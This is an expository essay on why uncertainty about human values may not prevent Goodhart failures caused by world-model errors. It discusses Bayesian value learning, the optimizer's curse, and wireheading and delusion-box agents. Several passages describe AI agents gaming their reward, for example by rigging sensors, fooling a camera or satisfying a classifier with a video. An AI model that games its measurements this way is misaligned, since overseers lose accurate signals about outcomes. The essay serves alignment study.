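# Goodhart failures from world-model error, and whether uncertainty can prevent them

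## The Bayesian argument for uncertainty about values, and the predictions it relies on

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. The reference page *Goodhart's Law* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate below, illustrates it with a story about a Soviet factory. Planners graded the factory on how many shoes it produced, and it began making a larger number of tiny, useless shoes. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

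An AI system with a written objective can have the same problem. Programmers cannot list everything people care about, so the system optimizes an imperfect stand-in. A Goodhart failure is a loss of true value that comes from optimizing hard for such a stand-in. Stronger optimization makes the loss worse, because the plans that score best on the stand-in include those it overrates. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes this as a general problem for powerful agents, since optimization tends to amplify whatever error the designers made in defining the objective.

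One proposed protection is to leave the agent uncertain about what people value, so that it spreads its effort over many possibilities instead of pushing a single objective to the limit. This is meant to address mistakes about what is good, but it may do nothing when the agent is wrong about what its actions will do.

### The expected-utility rule

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions. To choose well, it needs a *world model* and a *utility function*. The world model predicts what will follow from each action, including what the agent's own sensors will show. The utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz stresses that this function represents everything the agent ultimately cares about, not just material goods.

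*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes writing values directly into an agent as very challenging and contrasts it with value learning, in which the agent learns values from its programmers, other people or its environment. A Bayesian agent starts with many *value hypotheses*. Each is a candidate utility function, a guess at how good each outcome is for people. The *prior* is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. When evidence arrives, such as a programmer's complaint about a broken vase, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of that complaint if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

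On whatever probabilities it currently has, the agent rates an action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ_u P(u) Σ_o P(o|a) u(o)

The inner sum gives the expected utility of action *a* if value hypothesis *u* is the right account of what people want. It weights the utility u(o) of each outcome *o* by P(o|a), the world model's probability that *o* follows from *a*, and adds the results. The outer sum averages these expected utilities across all value hypotheses, weighting each by P(u), the agent's current probability for that hypothesis. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a simple argument for this weighting, which is that an adequate decision rule should consider all the outcomes an act might bring about, not only the best or the most likely, and should give more probable outcomes proportionally more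 weight.

Value uncertainty is a probability distribution over value hypotheses, combined with a single world model. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) presents and then criticizes the argument that value uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law. According to the argument, once the designers have expressed their uncertainty as probabilities over utility functions, maximizing expected value is the best policy by the standards of decision theory. Demski accepts this under a strong condition, that the true utility function comes from the given distribution and the distribution also accounts for everything that could count as evidence. The argument would also hold if the distribution captured a person's precise subjective uncertainty, but Demski doubts that any program will contain such a distribution.

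### Armstrong's 1,005 variables

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (Armstrong, 2018) gives the best-known illustration of the argument, an allocation problem. There are 1,005 variables that people might care about, and each starts at zero and cannot go below it. The agent knows that people care about 5 of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It can divide a budget of 1,000 among the variables, and each variable ends up at the square root of the amount spent on it, so returns diminish.

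Suppose first that the designers tell the agent to maximize the average of the 5 known variables, the only ones they can name. It spends 200 on each, which brings each to about 14, and leaves the other thousand at zero. This is the ordinary Goodhart failure, because those thousand include a hundred things that people care about.

The designers also know that another hundred variables matter, and they can define the objective as the average of all 105 variables that people care about. The agent cannot compute this average, but it can compute its expected value, since each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. With square-root returns, the best spending on a variable is proportional to the square of its weight, so each known variable gets a hundred times as much as each unknown one, or about 67 compared with 0.67. The known variables end up at 8.2 and the unknown ones at 0.82.

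Armstrong's third objective is the minimum of the 105 variables that matter, which represents the idea that human value is fragile, in the sense that losing any one part of it is very bad. The agent again maximizes the expected value. Any variable it neglects has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that sets the score, so it brings all 1,005 to the same level, close to 1.

| What the agent maximizes | Each of the 5 known variables | Each of the other 1,000 | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 that matter |
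|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last two objectives look fairly similar here, so Armstrong separates them by making some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times the investment to reach a given value. An agent that maximizes the expected average mostly neglects these, leaving them at about 0.02. With 99 stiff variables, an agent that maximizes the expected minimum makes the extra investment and holds every variable at about 0.45. In Armstrong's graph, this agent neglects the stiff variables while there are few of them, betting that none of them matters, and treats all variables alike only once about 40 are stiff. But the set-up he describes implies equal treatment from the first stiff variable onward,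 because abandoning a single one frees only 4 percent of the budget and brings a one-in-ten chance of scoring zero. The position of the switch in the graph therefore deserves little weight, though the ordering of the three objectives does not depend on it.

Much of the improvement comes from specific knowledge, and uncertainty alone would not have produced it. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong takes a proxy V and a true utility U, and defines W as the difference, so that U = V + W. If the agent's uncertainty about W is symmetric, with every possible error as likely as its mirror image, the expected value of W is zero under any policy, so the agent maximizes V exactly as before. In his example of a nail factory, V counts straight pieces of metal and U counts true nails. The mirror image of U is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, an implausible goal. If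 the agent is told that maximizing V produces less true utility than some default policy, its uncertainty is no longer symmetric and it stops maximizing V blindly. A commenter replied that this restriction rules out little by itself, because the agent can look for another policy that also scores very high on V and that the restriction does not cover.

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, applies the idea to a robot in a grid world. The robot loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches its goal and 100 points for running over a baby. With no further instruction, it avoids the baby but crushes the vases. Armstrong proposes treating the baby as one example of the things people do not want crushed. From a set of labelled examples, the robot infers that people value about one in six objects, each a tenth as much as a baby. A route that takes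 nine turns and crosses two unfamiliar objects then has an expected reward of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3, which the robot can compare with that of longer, safer routes. The robot can also learn that its teachers are overconfident. If they revise their estimate of the share of valued objects from one in twelve to one in nine to one in six and then stop, while their complaints keep implying one in three, the robot adopts one in three. Armstrong concludes that if people account for all their uncertainty well, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

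Armstrong later limited this claim. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) still defends averaging over utility functions, but says that Goodhart problems will always remain if the list of variables leaves out something important. This limit also concerns what the value hypotheses contain. Armstrong cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the rest to extreme values. If every version of an objective is written in terms of world GDP and human survival, averaging over them will not produce any concern for human happiness.

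### One set of predictions for every value hypothesis

In each of these examples, the agent knows what its actions do. It knows that money raises a variable by the square-root rule, or that driving over a vase breaks it. Real agents have to predict the effects of their actions, and these predictions enter the expected-utility rule through P(o|a). That term does not contain *u*, so the agent uses the same predictions for every value hypothesis.

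Because of this, the two sums can change places:

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o|a) ū(o), where ū(o) = Σ_u P(u) u(o)

So for any single choice on present evidence, an agent with a thousand value hypotheses and one world model rates its plans exactly as it would with one fixed utility function, the average ū. Averaging can offset errors in the utilities, since ū falls between a hypothesis that rates an outcome too high and one that rates it too low, but it doesn't change the probabilities.

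To see what happens to an error in those, write Q(o|a) for the true probability that outcome *o* follows action *a*. Under one value hypothesis, the agent overstates the action's worth by

Σ_o [P(o|a) − Q(o|a)] u(o)

and its overall rating is off by the weighted average of these amounts. Averaging shrinks errors that are independent of each other, which is why a hundred thermometers with unrelated faults give a better reading together than any one of them alone. The value hypotheses are more like a hundred people reading the same faulty thermometer. If they broadly agree about which outcomes are good, their errors all point the same way, and the average cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. Some cancellation is possible if the hypotheses disagree sharply, so that one of them welcomes an outcome that the others dread. But that is luck, and the prediction is as wrong as it was before.

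Suppose, for example, that an agent running a city's water treatment has to choose between two plans. Plan A is the established treatment, whose results are certain, and Plan B is a new chemical dose. The agent has three value hypotheses, which might differ in how much weight people put on health, the river downstream and the cost of the supply. Each hypothesis scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Plan A scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 under the three. Plan B scores 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0 if the dose works and 0 under all three if it fails. The world model gives the dose a 0.99 chance of working, but the true chance is 0.10.

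| Value hypothesis | Plan A | Plan B, as the agent rates it | Plan B, at the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.990 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.891 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.990 | 0.10 |

By the agent's figures, B beats A by 0.29 under the first and third hypotheses and by 0.291 under the second. Any weighting of the three gives a margin between those two numbers, so the agent picks B whatever weights it uses. In reality, B is worse than A by 0.60, 0.51 and 0.60 under the three hypotheses respectively, so picking B causes a large loss under any weighting.

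The break-even points show that the agent's doubts about values have little effect on the decision. B is the better plan under the first and third hypotheses if its chance of working is above 0.70, and under the second if the chance is above two thirds. The weights on the hypotheses can therefore change the choice only if the world model's probability falls between two thirds and 0.70. Above that range the agent picks B whatever it believes about values, and below it the agent picks A. Learning more about what people want would not help. If the citizens told the agent which of the three hypotheses is correct, it would have no value uncertainty left and would still dose the water.

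The agent accounts for uncertainty about outcomes through the probability P(o|a). It assigns a one-in-a-hundred chance to the dose failing, but this estimate is far too low, and the rule doesn't account for the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

Armstrong's own problem behaves the same way after one small change. The agent that maximizes the expected minimum averages over more than 10^139 value hypotheses, one for each way to choose 100 variables out of 1,000. This is as thorough as value uncertainty could reasonably get. Suppose one of the 5 known variables does not respond to spending, but the world model predicts that it follows the square-root rule like the rest. The agent spreads its budget and expects a minimum of about 1. The actual minimum is 0 under every hypothesis, because all of them include the 5 known variables.

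Charlie Steiner raised a related worry in a comment on Armstrong's grid-world post. An AI that works out people's values inside a single model of the human may follow that model to disastrous results. Steiner was writing about the model an agent uses to interpret people, but the problem has the same structure, because all the conclusions the agent averages over depend on one model.

### Manheim's comment and Armstrong's reply

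In a comment on the post with the 1,005 variables, David Manheim called the approach useful but said it dealt with only some kinds of Goodhart error. He said it missed regime change, where the relationship to variables known to be important changes after optimization, and causal error, where an action has perverse effects on such variables.

Both terms come from the classification of Goodhart effects that Manheim developed with Scott Garrabrant. In their formula for regime change, the goal G equals the proxy M plus one constant when M is at or below a threshold, and M plus a different constant above it. Someone who has only seen values below the threshold can learn the relationship there perfectly and still be wrong about the higher values that optimization leads to. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the link between measured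 wind speed and storm damage no longer holds at the top of the scale. Its example of causal error is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Enough windmills in one area slow the wind, so the planner's use of the model makes it inaccurate.

The classification treats these as failures of a proxy, but each is also a failed prediction, and Goodhart's original remark about collapsing regularities can naturally be read the same way. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), similarly describes the law as people changing one variable and expecting a second to follow as past statistics suggest. The water-treatment agent could make either mistake. It might see from the plant's records that the chemical works at low doses and assume that a high dose will work too, or it might fail to predict that a chemical that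 works in the tank will then corrode the pipes. The agent has no false belief about what the citizens want in either case.

Uncertainty about metrics can help with some causal mistakes. A commenter on Demski's post argued that designers often choose a metric that only correlates with their goal, and that mixing several candidate metrics reduces the damage if some of them are causally tied to the goal. A plan that acts on the real cause should improve most of the candidates, while a plan that games one metric improves only that one. This seems right, but the mistake here is in *u*, the choice of what to optimize. The agent still needs correct predictions to tell which plans improve which metrics.

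Armstrong answered Manheim in a single line, which addressed only regime change. He wrote that if you expect such a change and include it in the utility, the agent's optimization becomes more conservative. This is correct for changes that somebody expects, and it makes little difference whether the expectation goes into the utility function or the world model. A water-treatment agent that gave the dose its true one-in-ten chance of working would choose plan A under every weighting of its value hypotheses. But the agent in the example does not expect the dose to fail, and its designers may have no better information. Armstrong had shown how to turn a known gap in people's knowledge of their values ("another hundred variables matter, and we cannot say which") into cautious behaviour. An agent that is 99 percent sure of a false prediction has no known gap to work from. Could it hold the same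 sort of doubt about its predictions as about its values, and would that doubt be large enough on the plans where the predictions are wrong?

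## How searching for the best plan finds errors in the agent's predictions

An agent that picks plans by their predicted results tends to pick ones whose predictions are wrong, even if its world model is accurate for most plans and underrates plans as often as it overrates them. To prevent the resulting failures, the agent's uncertainty would have to be largest for the plan it chooses.

### Why the highest score is unreliable

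A planning agent scores many candidate plans by expected utility and carries out the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true worth plus an error, which is positive when the world model overestimates the plan. A plan can therefore score highly because it is excellent, or because it is mediocre and has a large positive error. The agent can't tell these cases apart from the score, so choosing the highest-scoring plan also favours plans with large positive errors.

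Scoring a bad plan too high usually does more harm than scoring a good plan too low. An agent that misses a good plan can usually choose another that is nearly as good, but if the world model gives a disastrous plan the top score, the agent carries it out. So even if the errors average to zero across all the plans, the chosen plan's score can still be too high. An error that raises every score by the same amount does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Choosing a plan over a better one because the world model scored it too high is called model exploitation.

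The more plans an agent considers, the larger its worst overestimate tends to be. Among ten plans, the worst overestimate is probably modest, but among ten million there may be a few on which the world model is wildly wrong. The real value of a plan is often limited, since water can't be made cleaner once it is pure. Once the agent has found several excellent plans, any further plan that ranks above them probably does so mostly because of error. If the errors are mild and random, the chosen plan is still good, but not as good as predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant note that selecting harder on a measure with this kind of noise still brings more of the goal, though less than the measure indicates.

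A world model learns from experience, and a water plant's records cover only the few ways in which engineers have run it. There are far more ways that nobody has tried, so a wide search mostly considers plans with little or no data behind them. Some of these plans can do real damage, and the world model's errors are likely to be biggest on them because no experience has corrected its predictions.

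### Errors about sensors, consequences and missing variables

A sensor error is a mistaken belief about what a reading shows. Suppose the new chemical in the water plant coats the probe that measures contamination, so that the probe reads zero whatever is in the water. The agent correctly predicts the zero but wrongly takes it to mean clean water, so every dose strong enough to coat the probe gets a top score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar case from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The camera was working properly, and the error would lie in taking its picture as proof of a grasp.

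A consequence error is a mistaken belief about what an action will cause. It may come from a relation that holds in familiar conditions but fails outside them. For example, wind near the ground usually gets stronger with height, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A planner who learned the relation from short towers and extrapolated it upwards could badly overrate a very tall one.

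The agent may also mistake a correlation for a cause. If the engineers run a certain pump only on calm days, the records will show clean water whenever the pump is on. An agent that thinks the pump makes the water clean will turn the pump on in a storm and expect the same result.

Sometimes the world model lacks a variable altogether. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a self-driving car with a detailed model of streets, traffic signals, pedestrians and school zones. The model includes nothing inside the passenger's office building, such as hallways, documents or customers. Suppose the car can drop her at either of two doors, and she will miss a meeting if she uses the nearer one. The car predicts the same outcome for both, a delivered passenger, and chooses the nearer door. Armstrong warned that Goodhart problems remain if the value hypotheses leave out something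 important, and the same is true of the world model. Even if a value hypothesis gives great weight to the passenger's working day, it cannot affect the choice of door if the car predicts nothing about her day.

The errors also differ in what the agent sees afterwards. If the dose fails, a working probe will show that the water is bad, but a coated probe will show the result the agent predicted.

### How these errors match the four Goodhart variants

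Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four variants by how the proxy diverges from the goal. For a planning agent, the proxy is the predicted score, so each variant corresponds to one or more kinds of error in the world model.

| Variant | How the proxy and the goal come apart | Matching error in a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise | Small random errors of any kind |
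| Extremal | Selection leads to states where the old relation fails | Consequence error outside the familiar range, or a sensor beyond its limits |
| Causal | The optimizer's own action breaks the relation | Correlation taken for cause, or an action that unexpectedly disturbs a sensor |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals breaks the relation | Wrong predictions about other people, or readings that someone has falsified |

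In the simplest case of regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the most fundamental because it occurs with any inexact measure. An agent that knew how noisy its predictions were could lower its highest scores to compensate, but it would have no reason to do so for a false prediction it was confident in.

Extremal effects include the regime change described earlier and "model insufficiency", where the relation stays the same but the agent has learned a simplified version of it. For example, a straight line may fit a curve closely over the range the records cover. The search for the best plan then leads the agent to where the curve bends away from the line.

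The causal variant is harder to match to prediction error, because Manheim and Garrabrant say that it requires no misunderstanding of the relationships, since the action itself changes them. But if an agent scores plans by their predicted effects and fails to foresee such a change, as with the windmills that slow the wind, its prediction is wrong.

A missing variable, listed in the classification as an "ignored additional cause", can produce several of these effects, depending on how it behaves. If it varies like the noise the planner already allows for, it only makes the regressional effect worse. If its distribution is different, the model is insufficient. If its influence is nonlinear, the result is a regime change.

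In the adversarial variant, another party can put errors where the search will find them. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model in which a regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an extra quantity X. Another party who knows this promotes cases in which both X and their own goal are high. When the regulator selects for a high metric, it also selects for X, and so advances the other party's goal. Similarly, a chemical supplier who knew which tests the water-treatment agent relied on could develop a product that passes them but is useless in the pipes.

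One of their causal examples involves no wrong prediction. A teacher who changes students' grades knows that this raises the measure of learning without adding to the learning.

### Wanting a good reading and believing a false one

The teacher and the agent with the coated probe both get a good reading and a bad outcome. But the teacher aims for a good reading, while the agent aims for clean water and believes the water is clean.

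*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a notation for this difference. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding. The paper distinguishes an inner reward, ř, from the reward the agent observes, r, and connects them by a "self-delusion function" d, so that r = d(ř). The function d leaves the reward unchanged if the sensor is intact, and turns every inner reward into 1 if the agent has rigged the sensor to report 1. An agent that wants a good reading maximizes r and may know exactly what d does, while an agent with a sensor error aims for a high ř but is wrong about d.

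In the best-known analysis of the first kind of agent, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the environment and a program for the box to run on the incoming observations. Ring and Orseau consider four idealized agents with unlimited computing power.

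The reinforcement-learning agent, which maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations, sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. By one estimate, it does this at the latest when P, the probability it gives to the box existing, exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects an average of 0.5 without the box therefore uses it by the time it is about 67 percent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 does so by about 91 percent.

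The goal-seeking agent uses the box to produce the observations that count as reaching its goal. The prediction-seeking agent, which aims to predict its inputs correctly, uses it to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because it tries to learn as much as possible about its environment and would lose information by using the box all the time. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not prove them rigorously. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10^16.

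The fault is in these agents' objectives, not in any false belief about the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box exists, and the reinforcement learner correctly predicts that using it will bring a reward of 1. A more accurate world model would only help the agent find the box sooner.

### Utility functions that refer to the world

A natural fix is to have the agent evaluate the world instead of a reward signal. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learners will pursue reward whether or not this achieves what their designers intended. He proposed agents that instead calculate utility from their history of interaction with the environment and can be uncertain which utility function is right.

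In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski calls the general design an observation-utility agent. Such an agent judges future plans with its current utility function. It does not predict what score its evaluation system will give later, so it gains nothing by corrupting that system. The current utility function can include uncertainty about what people want, so the agent with many value hypotheses from the previous section can have this design.

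The choice of input to the utility function still matters. Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges by training a classifier to recognize successful bridge-building in camera footage. The system could satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Its trainers could add examples of this trick labeled as failures, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

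Demski's next design applies the classifier to the state of the world model. The system first learns a model of the physical world, trained only on how well it predicts. It then learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. It should reject the video for the right reason, because the plan doesn't involve a bridge. If the physical model changes, the system can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

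Even this design could learn the wrong goal, because the rule "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" fits the training examples at least as well as the intended rule. More examples cannot separate the two rules, since nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. Demski suggests also asking people to judge hypotheses about the goal, for instance by considering imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. But this requires explaining the system's learned model in terms people understand.

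*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) works through an example in which defining utility over a learned model removes the agent's incentive to use a delusion box. The environment has three true-or-false variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent gets utility 1 whenever its action variable matches the hidden one. The three variables repeat a cycle of seven states, with a 1 percent chance at each step of departing from that cycle. The hidden variable always has the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time.

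The agent can also overwrite both of its observations. Hibbard proves that it will not do this once it has learned the right model. Without real observations, it would have to guess the hidden variable, and its guesses would get worse as chance departures from the rules accumulate. Its utility depends on matching the variable, so it predicts lower utility if it overwrites its observations. Hibbard adds that in a fully predictable environment the agent could stop observing once it had learned the rules. He also notes that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

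The proof assumes an agent with the correct model. Hibbard points out that the utility function refers to the hidden variable in the agent's model, not the one in the environment. He also mentions that the chance departures might coincide with the agent's actions, and the agent could then wrongly learn that its actions cause them. He considers this very unlikely after a long training period, but it would be a consequence error in an agent with no wish to deceive itself.

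A sensor error is just as easy to add. The environment has a resting state in which all three variables stay false, and a single chance departure from the usual cycle can put it there. Suppose that after training both sensors jam and permanently read "false". If the jam starts at the right point in the cycle, the agent can explain the readings as one such departure. It concludes that the environment is at rest, sets its own variable to false at every step and computes a utility of 1. But the real environment keeps cycling, and the hidden variable is false in only three of the seven states. A very long rest would be improbable, but the agent can't infer a jam instead, because its model doesn't include that possibility.

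In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that model-based utility functions require an accurate model, and says that agents with inaccurate ones will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. If he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, even though his utility function correctly values dry hair and survival. Defining utility over the world gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working and to learn more, but the agent cannot act on that reason to correct an error it does not suspect.

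### Human values also depend on a world model

Clean water appears in both the agent's world model and the citizens'. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that value learning cannot rely on such a match. People mostly value things they infer, such as the happiness of others, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. A person's values are therefore a function of these inferred quantities, called latent variables, in that person's world model, which may be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

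The AI could plan with the person's world model, but it would then adopt that model's false predictions. If it uses its own model, that model may not represent the things the person cares about. The term u(o) in the expected-utility rule assumes that the utility function and the predicted outcome use the same concepts. Adding more value hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because each one must also be translated into the concepts of the AI's model.

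The selection effect can also favor errors in a person's judgement. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns values by showing someone pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a remote country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, but otherwise does not notice the killing. The AI learns that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. By optimizing the person's estimate of how good each world is, it has found something that distorts the estimate.

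People could rank the AI's possible actions directly, without the pictures, but they cannot work out all the effects of an action and may be wrong about the ones they consider. Some actions may not fit people's world model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

Wentworth's argument is conceptual and treats the human as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. He grants that many latent variables correspond to something real. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the world and is useful for prediction, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognize it. For such concepts, the translation may be difficult but not impossible. The problem is most serious when the human concept is itself confused. AI designers can do little about this, because they cannot choose people's world models.

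### Agents without an explicit world model

Many AI systems have no separate part that predicts outcomes. They learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions directly from what they observe. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions the policy itself contains a world model, whose predictions can be wrong.

Their theorem is about an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose transition probabilities stay constant and whose state the agent sees in full. The agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An observer can then extract from its choices an estimate of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, and the error of the estimate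 is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. For example, it might have to make an action succeed either at most 30 times in 100 tries or more than 30 times. Its choice indicates which outcome it is more likely to achieve, and moving the threshold narrows the estimate of the action's chance of success. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the extracted model was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

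The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an agent can handle 101 sub-goals at 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time is off by at most about 7 percentage points. For a transition with a 1 percent chance, the limit is about 1.5 points, so a model could give it zero probability and still satisfy the guarantee. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that such an agent may not need to learn some improbable transitions.

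For the untested dose in the water plant, which worked one time in ten, the limit would be about 4.5 points, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions could not have rated the dose's chance of working at 99 percent. But those conditions include competence at goals that depend on the dose, and we have no basis for assuming the agent has that competence when nobody has tried the dose.

The theorem also does not apply to agents with only immediate goals, which Richens and colleagues prove need not learn the transition probabilities at all. For agents that do contain a world model, the theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also does not determine some causal relations between variables that change at the same time. In another version of the result, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent performs well according to its own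 world model instead of in the real environment. The same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

The main theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it does not cover sensor errors. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and considers agents that see only part of the state. It also describes a limiting case in which every state produces the same observation. The best policies then do not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the agent's behavior.

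## The view that one prior over worlds and values is enough

The agent that dosed the city's water was uncertain about what people want but not about its own predictions. A defender of the Bayesian argument can reply that this imbalance is the whole problem. An agent that averages over guesses about values can also average over guesses about how the world works. If it does both well, it should need no special protection against Goodhart's law.

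### The joint rule

A joint prior gives a probability P(m,u) to each pair of a world model *m* and a value hypothesis *u*. The agent then rates an action by

EU(a) = Σ_(m,u) P(m,u) Σ_o P(o|a,m) u(o)

The inner sum works as before, except that the probabilities of the outcomes now depend on the world model. The outer sum averages over pairs of world models and value hypotheses. When evidence arrives, the agent updates the probabilities of the pairs using Bayes' rule, as it did with its value hypotheses.

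In the simplest case, the world model m and the utility function u are independent, so P(m,u) = P(m)P(u). The sums then separate, and a single choice depends only on the average utility ū and a blended prediction, Σ_m P(m) P(o|a,m). For that choice, the agent acts exactly like an agent with a single world model that makes the blended prediction. The two agents differ once they can learn, because evidence can shift the first agent's weight from one world model to another.

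There are good reasons to allow dependence between worlds and values in the prior. Wentworth's pointers problem is that a utility function may use concepts that the agent's world model lacks. With a joint prior, the designers can write each value hypothesis in the terms of the world model it goes with, so a hypothesis about the welfare of fish downstream belongs only with world models that contain fish. The designers still have to write these hypotheses, which was the hard part of Wentworth's problem. People's behavior is also evidence about both the world and their values. If the citizens vote against the new chemical, they may know that it fails, or they may dislike its price. If the agent later learns that the chemical works, it should become more confident that they dislike the price.

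### What the rule guarantees

Let V(a) be the true worth of action *a*, which is the inner sum above for the true pair. Let *e* be everything the agent has observed, and let a*(e) be the action with the highest average worth given *e*. Assume that the true pair is drawn at random from the agent's own prior, and that *e* is then drawn with the probabilities that pair implies.

Compare the agent with any other policy π, which chooses π(e) after seeing the same evidence. Since a*(e) has the highest average worth given *e*,

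E[V(a*(e)) | e] ≥ E[V(π(e)) | e]

This holds for every *e*, so it also holds when we average over all the evidence the agent might have seen. No policy, however cautious, does better on average.

The agent's estimate for its chosen action is S(e) = E[V(a*(e)) | e]. Fixing *e* also fixes the choice, so the average of V(a*(e)) − S(e) is zero for each *e* and therefore zero overall. Choosing the action with the highest estimate does not bias that estimate. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves both results for a choice among *n* options. They also hold for longer tasks if *a* stands for a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation.

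The guarantee holds only if the prior matches the process that produces the truth. When the agent gives a pair of world and values a probability of 0.2, that pair must be the true one in a fifth of such cases. This is a much stronger condition than giving the true pair some probability, though an agent whose prior excludes the true pair is even worse off. The agent must also update on all its evidence without mistakes, search all its options, and measure its value hypotheses on a common scale. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average over cases, and a single case can end in disaster.

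On a weaker reading, the guarantee holds for any prior, because an agent always expects, by its own probabilities, to do as well as possible and not to be disappointed. An agent with one false world model expects this too, so the argument can't rest on that reading. The useful version concerns actual results, and it is close to the condition under which Demski accepted the case for value uncertainty, extended to cover predictions.

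### The optimizer's curse and its correction

The second result rules out what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, the selection effect that makes a top-scoring plan's score too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does, and the best option's estimation error averages zero.

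*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by that much on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54. Correlation between the errors usually reduces this bias. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will then pick an option whose estimate is too high. If both estimates always err in the same direction, that chance falls to 50 percent and the bias disappears.

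The optimizer's curse also weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made it appear to weaken too fast. If three options lie one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first printed. At three standard deviations it falls to 0.07, and the decision maker picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

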